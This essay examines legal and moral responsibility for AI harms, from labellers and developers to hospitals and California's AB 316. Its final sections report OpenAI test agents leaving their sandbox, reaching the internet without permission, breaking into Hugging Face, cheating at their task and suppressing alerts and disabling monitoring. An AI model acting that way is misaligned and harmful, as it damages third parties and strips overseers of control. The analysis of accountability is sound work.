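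The patient whose melanoma the tool missed has dealt only with the hospital. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), a commentary on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, says that nobody in an AI supply chain can see all of it. That limits what each contributor could foresee, and so what each may owe to a patient they have never dealt with.

### The labeller

The labeller controlled one answer and had no say in how anyone used it. English courts readily find a duty of care when a careless act directly injures someone, but they are more cautious when other people's decisions come between the act and the injury. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger hurt in a crash. Like the labeller, the inspector only gave a verdict that others relied on. But the inspector had examined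 the aircraft that crashed, whereas the labeller looked at another patient's photograph, and the labeller's verdict was one of thousands.

The labeller can also point out that others had a chance to catch the mistake. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the case behind the modern law of negligence, the manufacturer's duty depended on goods reaching the consumer with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". A labeller may reasonably expect the developer to check labels before training on them and to test the model afterwards.

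A labeller's liability depends largely on what they knew. A dermatologist labelling photographs for a cancer tool can easily foresee that a wrong label might lead to a missed cancer. Someone who compares two chatbot answers without knowing which product they are for can foresee very little, and a court may well treat the eventual harm as too remote.

Even a good claim may be worthless if the labeller cannot pay damages. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, one worker for Outlier, a platform owned by the labelling firm Scale AI, says they earned $20–30 for comparing chatbot answers, then lost their account without being paid.

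### A mistake or a bad instruction?

Suppose the guidelines told labellers to mark any evenly coloured lesion under six millimetres as benign. A labeller who followed them would give a small, evenly coloured melanoma the same wrong label as one who clicked the wrong button. Only the second labeller would have made a mistake, and following an employer's or client's instruction is not usually careless unless the danger is obvious.

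A mistake in the labelling instructions may be obvious to some labellers and not to others. Under the Bolam test, English law judges professionals against a responsible body of opinion in their own profession. If the instructions say to mark small, evenly coloured moles as harmless, a dermatologist hired for medical judgement should probably object that some melanomas look like that, but a crowd worker with no medical training would have no reason to.

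The person who wrote the guidelines is a better target than any one labeller, because they have more influence and normally a clear idea of what the labels are for. This makes a duty to future patients easier to establish and the harm less remote. The writer is usually an employee, so in practice the claim will be against the employer. An outside doctor who wrote the guidelines as a consultant might have professional insurance and be worth suing separately.

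The engineer who merged the answers controlled how disagreements between labellers were resolved. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. The vote nearly halves the errors, but it discards every dissent, including that of a lone labeller who correctly wrote "malignant". The engineer could instead have sent all split votes to a specialist. On the same assumptions, 48% of the photographs would need review, and if the specialist always got them right, only 0.8% of the labels would remain wrong. A court could ask whether that much review was reasonable to expect for a cancer tool. Voting would not correct errors caused by the six-millimetre rule, because all three labellers would follow it.

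### What working conditions can prove

Some wrong labels are nobody's fault, because experts disagree about hard cases. In a 2017 *BMJ* study by Elmore and colleagues, 187 American pathologists examined skin biopsies. Their diagnoses matched those of an expert panel in 43% of early invasive melanomas and 72% of more advanced ones. Labellers working from photographs are unlikely to do better, since pathologists look at the tissue under a microscope. Preference feedback has no expert panel to settle disagreements. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time on which answer was better.

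Labellers often disagree, which makes it hard to prove that an individual labeller was careless. But the disagreement makes the case against the developer easier to prove, because a firm that knows about it has a reason to collect several opinions and examine the conflicts.

Time limits can also shift the blame from the labeller to whoever set them, if nobody could have done the job properly in the time allowed. In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that contract workers who rated answers from Google's chatbot had as little as three minutes for some tasks. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) describes a lawsuit accusing Scale AI of giving workers too little time to write safe responses to questions about self-harm and violence. These are allegations, and neither report includes a count of the wrong labels that resulted. A claimant would need to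 measure this, for example by comparing error rates on rushed and unrushed batches.

The liable party may not be the labelling firm. Runyon (2025), writing for Thomson Reuters, attributes overtime pressure on data workers partly to the timelines of the companies that buy the work, and notes that there may be several tiers of subcontractors. Buyers sometimes disclaim responsibility for conditions further down the chain. *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (Meyer, 2023) reports that when workers for the labelling firm Appen complained in 2023, Google replied that Appen was responsible for its own working conditions. This would be a weak answer to a patient's claim if Google had set the deadlines, because a firm can be negligent in commissioning work as well as in doing it.

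Sometimes a language model made the label instead of a person. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise texts. They estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of these workers had used a language model to do it. The marketplace's *Participation Agreement* forbids workers to substitute automated methods for their own judgement, so a worker who does this breaks the contract and may also be careless. If a developer deliberately uses a model as its labeller, there is no worker to blame, and the patient would have to show that the developer was careless to rely on that model or to leave its labels unchecked.

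### When a firm answers for its labellers

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. This helps the patient because a labelling firm is more likely than a labeller to have money and insurance. The patient must still prove that the labeller was negligent. A labeller who sensibly followed the six-millimetre rule committed no wrong, so the patient's claim would be against the employer of the person who wrote the rule.

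Most labelling contracts classify the labeller as an independent contractor, and a firm is usually not vicariously liable for what an independent contractor does. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the bank had paid a doctor to examine job applicants, many of whom later alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank was not vicariously liable because the doctor was in business on his own account. A labeller who picks up tasks from several platforms in spare hours is in a somewhat similar position to the doctor. One who depends on a single firm and works under close supervision looks much more like an employee, even if the contract says otherwise.

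American courts also look beyond the contract's wording. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the test is whether the hirer controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work. TELUS Digital's *Contributor Services Agreement* gives labellers control over the manner and means of their work, as well as their schedule and tools, but requires them to follow all the firm's specifications and correct their work on request. Claru AI's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* gives the firm more control. It calls the labeller an independent contractor, but lets the firm record keystrokes and screens, require training and calibration exercises, and treat its own quality scores as final. A patient's lawyer would use those clauses as evidence of control.

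Labellers are already suing over their employment status. The 2024 suit against Scale AI includes such a claim, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports another, brought by workers who want the minimum wage, overtime and breaks. A win for the workers would not settle the patient's case, because California's statutory test for employment rights makes it harder for firms to treat workers as contractors than the common-law test for injuries to outsiders does. In *Barclays*, the UK Supreme Court also declined to align vicarious liability with the statutory definition of a worker. Still, documents disclosed in these suits could show how much control the firms had over labellers.

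If the labeller really is a contractor, the patient can still argue that the labelling firm was itself negligent, for example by assigning medical photographs to people without the right training or skipping checks it had promised. The firm controls recruitment, pace and quality control for thousands of labels, so it has much more influence on the AI's behaviour than any one labeller. Its main defence is likely to be that it sold data to a specialist developer and could not know how the developer would use it.

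### The firms that made the tool, and the doctors who rated it

The developer that trained the model controlled the data, the checks and the tests. The firm that adapted it chose the medical use and could test the finished tool on patients like the hospital's. According to Enyo Law, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is in many circumstances likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the maker of a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable for a use it could not foresee. The original developer trained its model specifically on medical images, so it would have difficulty arguing that a missed cancer was unforeseeable.

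In the Taskforce's example, cited by Mandagere, the developer of a tool that reads scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, to be hard for radiologists to spot, and to cause harm. One firm may argue that another should have tested the model, and the second may argue that it relied on the first. Neither argument necessarily defeats the claim, since both firms may have been careless.

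A doctor who taps "agree" under a wrong diagnosis may not know that the rating will be used for training, and it will have little influence on the model unless many doctors share the same bias. The doctor owes the usual duty to the patient in the room, but a duty to another doctor's future patients would extend the law considerably. The developer decides to train on unchecked ratings, as OpenAI did with the thumbs-up ratings from users that helped to make a version of GPT-4o too flattering. Users who deliberately submit false ratings to corrupt a model are more likely to be liable, but a patient would have to identify them first.

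### The hospital's own duty

The hospital chose the tool and decided how far doctors should rely on it. If a doctor carelessly accepted the answer "benign", the hospital is vicariously liable in the ordinary way. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes a harder case in which the doctor reasonably relied on the tool but the tool was wrong. The doctor then has a good defence, and the patient may have to pursue the firms that developed or supplied the tool.

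An English patient may be able to avoid that search because a hospital's duty to its patients is non-delegable. If the hospital gives the work to someone else, it remains liable for their negligence. In the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The Supreme Court held that the education authority's duty extended to the contractors' negligence. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's view that an NHS Trust, the public body that runs a hospital, cannot escape liability by blaming a diagnostic tool's developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide. Mishcon de Reya explain that this applies even if the trust was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

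The scope of the duty is less certain than these summaries suggest. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the rule in *Woodland* as covering harm caused by the contractor's negligence. If the tool missed the melanoma even though everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care, the hospital could argue that it is not liable because nobody was negligent.

The hospital could also argue that it bought equipment and did not delegate the diagnosis. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a tool with a hidden flaw injured a worker's eye. The House of Lords held that the employer was not liable because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed that result for employees in 1969, but not for patients. The Taskforce's view is stronger when the software itself gives the diagnosis, because it then does work a doctor would otherwise do.

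A hospital may owe no non-delegable duty to patients who never come under its care. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), a London hospital tested a tissue sample sent from Jordan and used an outside laboratory to prepare it. The laboratory was negligent, but the Court of Appeal held that the hospital had no non-delegable duty to the parents, who were not its patients in the usual sense. Someone who only uploads a photograph to a remote service could face the same objection.

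In the United States, hospitals are often liable for the negligence of independent doctors whom patients reasonably took for hospital staff. This doctrine, called apparent agency, fits software from an outside supplier less well, so a patient is more likely to have to either prove that the hospital itself was negligent or sue the developer.

### Many hands, one bill

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in government. When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for even a plainly bad result. The missed melanoma raises the same problem. The labeller made a small error, the engineer used an ordinary voting rule, the developer trusted its supplier, and the hospital trusted the developer. Each can say, with some truth, that the harm also depended on someone else's decision.

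In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) considers this spread of causes the main challenge in allocating liability for AI. Kim thinks that describing machines as autonomous and unpredictable obscures this challenge by making human control seem weaker than it is. *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) proposes that courts look for hazardous conditions instead of single errors. Under that approach, the patient would show that the developer combined a crude guideline with rushed labelling and no specialist review. This makes carelessness easier to prove, but the patient must still prove causation.

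Tort law also reduces the problem by allowing several defendants to be liable for one injury. In English law, if several wrongdoers are each legally responsible for the same indivisible harm, they are jointly and severally liable, which means the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. A defendant who pays can then seek contribution from the others. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the court sets shares that are just and equitable given each party's responsibility for the damage.

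American states differ, and many have restricted joint and several liability. Suppose the patient has lost $200,000 in earnings and treatment costs, and a court values the pain and distress at $100,000. It finds the developer 60% responsible, the labelling firm 30% and the hospital 10%, but the labelling firm is bankrupt. Leaving aside special caps on medical claims, the patient would recover:

| Rule | From the two solvent defendants | Lost to the patient |
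|---|---|---|
| Full joint and several liability | $300,000 | $0 |
| California: joint for economic loss, separate shares for pain and distress | $270,000 | $30,000 |
| Separate shares for everything | $210,000 | $90,000 |

The rule therefore determines who bears the risk that a contributor cannot pay. If each defendant pays only its own share, a developer could benefit from using a labelling firm with few assets, because any blame assigned to that firm reduces the developer's share.

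Under the 1978 Act, the hospital trust can recover a contribution only from someone who is also liable to the patient for the same damage. If a court held the trust liable but found that the developer owed no duty, or had taken reasonable care, the trust could not claim a contribution from the developer on the basis of negligence. It would then depend on its purchase contract, which is why Clyde & Co advise healthcare providers to obtain robust indemnities.

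### What the contracts say

According to Enyo Law, contracts are likely to remain the main way to allocate liability within an AI supply chain. A contract can do this with an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually including its legal costs. In published terms, who indemnifies whom depends largely on who drafted the contract. Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024) puts the risk on its customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses its *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) when it buys services, and that agreement puts much of the risk on suppliers.

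| Contract | Who must cover an outsider's claim? | Relevant limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claru AI with labellers | The labeller, for any claim relating to the work | Claru AI's own liability stops at the fees paid for the project |
| TELUS Digital with labellers | The labeller, for losses attributable to the labeller's performance | TELUS Digital's own liability stops at three months' fees |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk with both sides | Whoever requested or performed the task | Amazon's own liability stops at its fees from that user's tasks over twelve months |
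| Scale AI with customers | The customer, for claims from its use of the output | Scale AI's own liability stops at six months' fees |
| Anthropic with suppliers | The supplier, for claims from its negligence or breach, or injuries related to its services | No indemnity to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's written instructions |

The contracts differ on who bears the loss from a bad guideline. Under Anthropic's terms, a supplier whose labellers faithfully applied Anthropic's written six-millimetre rule would not have to indemnify it for the resulting claim. Claru AI's labellers have no such exception. They promise work free of material errors, while the firm disclaims any warranty about its own specifications. Their indemnity, as written, is broad enough to reach a labeller who did exactly as instructed. But California law governs the contract, and courts there are reluctant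 to read a general indemnity as covering the indemnified party's own active negligence unless the wording is explicit. TELUS Digital's labellers agree, as far as the law allows, to indemnify the firm if a court decides that they were not independent contractors.

These indemnities are worth only what the person or firm giving them can pay. Anthropic requires suppliers to carry at least $1 million of general liability insurance per occurrence, and its cap on liability does not apply to the indemnity. An indemnity from a labeller who earns a few dollars per task is close to worthless against a claim for a late cancer diagnosis.

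Scale AI's standard terms also forbid using its output where an inaccuracy could lead to serious injury or death. A developer that trained a cancer tool on labels bought under those terms would be in breach. Customers who negotiate separate contracts, as large developers may well do, are not bound by this wording. Because a patient is not a party to the contract, neither the ban nor the "as is" disclaimer can by itself defeat a patient's negligence claim against Scale AI. The ban could still help the firm argue that it had no reason to foresee medical use.

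The published terms give customers much more limited protection in return. Scale AI indemnifies customers against claims that its technology infringes American intellectual property rights. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity for firms building on its models likewise includes claims that the output infringes intellectual property. Neither clause covers a wrong diagnosis. The firm that adapted the model may have promised the hospital an indemnity without being able to get a matching one from the model's developer, a gap that A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls a "delta risk".

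### Has anyone sued a labeller?

There appears to be no public claim or decision that a labeller or labelling firm is liable for what a model trained on its labels later did. The known lawsuits concern harm to the labellers themselves. In *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, workers allege that their platform exposed them to violent material without adequate warnings or support. *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (OECD, 2026) describes that year's suits against the data firm Mercor over the collection and sharing of workers' data.

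People harmed by a model's output can more easily pursue the developer than those who supplied the feedback. Mandagere reports that the claimants in *Raine v OpenAI*, a pending Californian case over a suicide, allege that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, owed legal duties. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed the user to crisis resources more than a hundred times.

The first claim against a labelling firm over its feedback might come from a developer that has already paid a patient and wants to recover the money. The public might never hear about it, because Scale AI's standard terms send most customer disputes to private arbitration, and Amazon Mechanical Turk's do the same for most disputes over tasks on its site.

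## If nobody chose the behaviour, is anybody responsible for it?

Suppose everyone involved in the missed melanoma did their job properly. The labellers were competent, the developer ran the tests that good developers run, and the hospital followed the instructions. The network still learned to look for rulers and missed the cancer. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a case in which someone is harmed and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

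### Matthias's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, restate the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could know about it and control it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do, so they cannot control it.
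3. Therefore nobody is fairly responsible for what it does.

Matthias thought society could either stop using learning machines, which seemed unrealistic, or keep using them and accept that nobody would be responsible for some of the harm. His argument covered legal liability as well as moral blame.

Taken literally, the argument that developers aren't responsible for machine behaviour they can't predict would excuse a developer who did no testing at all. At least one of its premises must therefore be too strong.

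The second premise uses "predict" loosely. McGill and colleagues could predict from testing that their network would miss roughly 135 of 1,000 similar melanomas, though not which ones. People are often responsible for harm they could foresee only in this general way. Someone who hits a child while driving too fast past a school can't excuse it by saying they didn't know which child might step out.

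The premise is more convincing when even the kind of failure is new, as reliance on rulers once was.

Matthias also had in mind machines that keep learning while people use them, and many trained systems don't. Once a skin classifier's weights are fixed, it normally gives the same photograph the same answer every time, so the developer can test it on photographs without rulers. Part of the developer's ignorance therefore comes from its decision about how much to test. A tool that keeps training on doctors' ratings is closer to what Matthias described, because a test in January may reveal little about the version in use by December. Even so, somebody decided to let the tool keep learning and could have retested each version.

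The first premise has a different weakness. People at the developer decided whether to train the network, what data to use, how to test it and when to release it, even though none of them controlled the final weights. Philosophers use the word "tracing" for basing responsibility on earlier decisions like these. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash, but is still to blame because of the earlier decision to drink and drive.

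But tracing works only if someone made a bad decision, and in the melanoma case as described nobody did. The philosophers Simpson and Müller accept that such cases will occur. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller point out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society tolerates this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would tolerate blameless harm from AI too, provided the technology reduces the total risk and keeps the risk to each individual as low as is technically feasible.

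Simpson and Müller's second condition can rule out a system that passes the first. In a hypothetical example, doctors miss 200 of 1,000 melanomas, or 20%, whatever the patient's skin colour. A classifier misses only 135, but that includes 90 of the 900 patients with lighter skin (10%) and 45 of the 100 with darker skin (45%). It misses about a third fewer melanomas overall but more than doubles the risk of a missed melanoma for patients with darker skin, so the second condition counts against using it on them.

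Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they think this reply comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. Engineers know what reasonable precautions for a bridge look like, but the dispute is about whether anyone can set equally clear standards for AI. They also cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who argued in 2015 that the law's usual assumptions about intention, knowledge and foreseeability may not fit machines whose behaviour emerges unpredictably. This is a good objection to the claim that nothing has changed, but it gives little support to Matthias's conclusion, because a developer can be plainly careless before anyone has worked out how much care is enough.

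### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame. The second is a gap in moral accountability, which arises when people cannot explain their decisions to one another. This gap exists when a doctor cannot tell the patient why the tool's output was "benign", whether or not anyone was at fault.

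Their third gap concerns public accountability, the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to citizens. A public hospital may be unable to do this if the explanation depends on software that a private firm keeps secret. The fourth, a gap in active responsibility, exists before any harm occurs. An engineer might think a good test score is all the job requires and never ask which patients the classifier will fail. Or the engineer might know about the duty to ask but lack the training or motivation to fulfil it.

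All of these gaps can arise without a machine that learns. In large organisations, it was already hard to blame any one person because so many people contributed to an outcome, which is known as the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes this problem worse because it is opaque. They worry that people who can count on an excuse will take less care, that fewer victims will receive compensation, and that public anger may fall on a scapegoat.

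The distinction is useful because closing one gap can leave the others open. If a hospital compensates a patient in full, she still may not know why the tool missed her cancer, and the engineer may be no more careful next time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the belief that new liability rules are enough "legal solutionism". They would rather design the technology and the organisations around it so that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and people can control it.

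### Liability without blame

People can be legally liable for harm without being morally to blame. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured her instructor. The English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver and found her liable, even though she was doing her best. Vicarious liability and strict liability for defective products don't depend on blame either.

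Matthias's conclusion therefore doesn't carry over to the law. Even if nobody deserves blame for the ruler rule, a legislature can decide that the developer or the hospital must pay for the harm. Whether it should depends on other questions, such as who can best prevent the harm or insure against it.

The argument still holds in a narrower form. Some learned behaviour is so new that no reasonable person would have expected it, so nobody may deserve blame for it. If the claim also depends on negligence, the injured person may go without compensation. This gap is real but much smaller than the one Matthias described, and it shrinks each time a kind of failure becomes known.

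### The defence that the AI acted by itself

A firm could argue in court that its AI, and not the firm, caused the harm. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The advice was incorrect, and the airline refused to pay him the discount. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

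The argument was weak because, even if the chatbot had been a person working for the airline, Air Canada would normally have been responsible for what that person told customers.

American courts have barely addressed the defence. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* says some AI developers have tried it. But the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis prepared for the state Assembly, calls it legally untested, and the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. The only attempt the committee describes was by Air Canada, a deployer defending a small claim in another country.

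The Assembly analysis explains how the defence might work. A defendant can sometimes escape liability if an independent event came between its conduct and the harm, and a firm might describe the AI's "decision" as such an event. Existing law limits this argument. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, another person's act does not excuse a defendant if the danger of that act was what made the defendant careless. If a firm was careless because it gave an agent too much freedom, it would have difficulty using what the agent did with that freedom as a defence.

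### What California's law bars

California legislated on this question without waiting for the courts. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the Assembly approved the final version of Assembly Bill 316 by 78 votes to none and that the bill became law on 13 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

The section applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. In the melanoma case, this includes the original developer, the firm that adapted the model and the hospital. A labelling firm is less clearly covered. Labels help to develop a model, but the section does not mention label suppliers, so the firm could argue that it isn't covered.

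The definition of AI requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs. A trained network clearly does this. The ABCD program probably falls outside the definition because it uses a fixed formula, but nobody would seriously claim that it acted by itself.

The central rule stops such a defendant from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section also preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that other people or firms were at fault. For the developer of the skin classifier, the line would probably run as follows:

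| The developer's argument | Does the section allow it? |
|---|---|
| The network taught itself to rely on rulers, so the network caused the harm | No |
| A carefully trained network would have missed this melanoma too | Yes, as evidence on causation |
| No reasonable developer would have thought to test for rulers | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The hospital should not have accepted photographs taken at home | Yes, as evidence of another's fault |

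The exceptions were added late. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce warned in June 2025 that courts might read the bill as barring any evidence about an AI system. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) describes amendments of 2 September that clarified which defences and evidence remained available. The Assembly analysis still records TechNet's objection that the bill risked creating strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability. The final text expressly keeps those arguments, so the objection is now much weaker.

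The section also does not help the plaintiff prove anything. The Assembly analysis gives the example of an imaginary company, XYZ Corp., whose navigation software accelerates a car at an unmarked road closure and injures a pedestrian. XYZ had skipped safety checks and had not tested the software properly around construction zones. The pedestrian can win by proving those failings, and XYZ cannot defend itself by saying that the AI made its own decision to accelerate. If XYZ had tested the software with reasonable care and the car had accelerated anyway, the pedestrian would still lose a negligence claim.

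The exception for foreseeability may be the difficult part. A developer cannot argue that the network caused the harm autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the network would learn. The same evidence may support both arguments, such as an expert's account of how the network learned the ruler rule in training without anyone noticing. A judge would have to admit that evidence on foreseeability but stop the defendant from using it to argue autonomy. In effect, the section rejects Matthias's conclusion while allowing a defendant to argue for the second premise.

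When a jury divides responsibility, the developer can blame the hospital, because the section allows evidence about the fault of any other "person or entity". But the developer should not be able to ask the jury to assign 40% of the fault to the software, because that would use the barred defence to reduce the developer's own share.

No published ruling that applies the section had come to light by early December 2026.

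### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The damage disclosed at first was limited. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the agents reached several credentials and some internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models.

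Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack another company. People there did, however, receive warnings and decide what to do about them. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, pieced together this sequence from OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent go online without permission | It did not shut the agent down |
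| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the test | Staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | Another alert revealed a serious breach of an internal system | It made partial fixes, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Agents from the tests broke into Hugging Face | It had not yet connected its models with the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A further alert came, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved | It shut down the research models on 23 July and stopped training on 25 July |
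| 29 July | OpenAI found one last checkpoint still running | |

The most important date for a negligence claim is 7 July, when OpenAI restarted the tests after three warnings. If it had kept them off, the agents from those tests could not have broken into Hugging Face three days later. A claimant could therefore prove causation without tracing the behaviour to a particular reward or explaining how the weights produced it. Causation is much harder to prove for the melanoma patient, who needs fifty retrained networks to do it.

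Foreseeability is more open to argument. The first three warnings concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems and unauthorised internet access. OpenAI could say that it had reason to expect similar incidents, but not an attack on another company. A claimant would answer that an agent that had already gone online without permission might well do damage there. The claimant seems to have the better argument, at least from 7 July, though that argument relies on a reconstruction by critics of the company.

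In July, an OpenAI spokesperson called the attack "an unprecedented incident" and promised a review with outside advisers and a technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). That description would help OpenAI argue that the attack was unforeseeable. OpenAI's response to California's lawsuit in November makes that argument harder. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the spokesperson Drew Pusateri said every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, which makes it sound like a known risk. Pusateri added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

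OpenAI had also loosened the agents' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that such testing was "totally normal". Following common practice helps a defendant, but does not by itself rule out liability. Saxe also thought that OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world.

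### Was the agent "rogue"?

Many headlines said the agent had gone rogue. Nguyen and colleagues object to the word because it suggests that the machine had its own intentions. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that OpenAI's managers set both the goals and the limits. Investigators who start by asking why the model misbehaved could end up "building the company's defense for it". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, similarly told Stokel-Walker that the agent did what OpenAI had asked, and did it by cheating.

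Others think this plays down something important. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" is accurate if it means only behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. Hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the incident as the first publicly known attack of its kind that an autonomous system of AI agents designed and carried out successfully, and says that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

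The two sides disagree less about liability than their language suggests. A zoo cannot excuse a tiger's escape by saying that the tiger acted on its own, because tigers' ability to do so is why the zoo needs a strong fence. Similarly, the better an agent is at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, the more care its developer should take to contain it. Hobbhahn agrees, telling Stokel-Walker that a company building AI has to be able to contain it.

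Nguyen and colleagues go further, saying there is no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled the agents. That claim is less certain. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes California's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Such agents may be very hard to control, or OpenAI's safeguards may have been poor, and the count does not indicate how serious each case was. Associated Press also reports that the complaint describes OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Whatever the explanation, a firm with that experience has more reason to stop a test when an alert comes in.

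Studying the agents' behaviour may also produce evidence about OpenAI's conduct. Training can reward cheating, so investigators who ask why the agents cheated may discover what the company chose to reward.

### Investigations and lawsuits

In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, including notes the agent had left for itself (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Iowa was one of the states (1430 KASI, *Iowa, 14 Other States Asking for Transparency, Accountability, From Open AI*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

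Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. By early November, Nguyen and colleagues also listed a US Senate subcommittee and the attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida among those investigating.

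These investigations could supply evidence that is still missing. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an outside report on the incident, but Nguyen and colleagues note that it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or the extent of the security breach. Those are among the first things a claimant in negligence would want to know.

California's recent AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it afterwards, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

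Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A court would be unlikely to award that much in damages for the limited harm initially disclosed. California also restricts negligence claims for purely financial loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court refused such damages to businesses that lost income because of a gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. If Hugging Face's main loss was the cost of investigating the break-in, its claim could face the same objection.

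The states have more freedom, because they can sue to protect the public. On 14 October, eight of them filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, mainly over its safety claims and harm to ChatGPT's users. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the suits also cite the company's admissions about Hugging Face, and that Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count addresses the incident more directly than a claim about ChatGPT, because Hugging Face was harmed by a test, not by a service it had bought.

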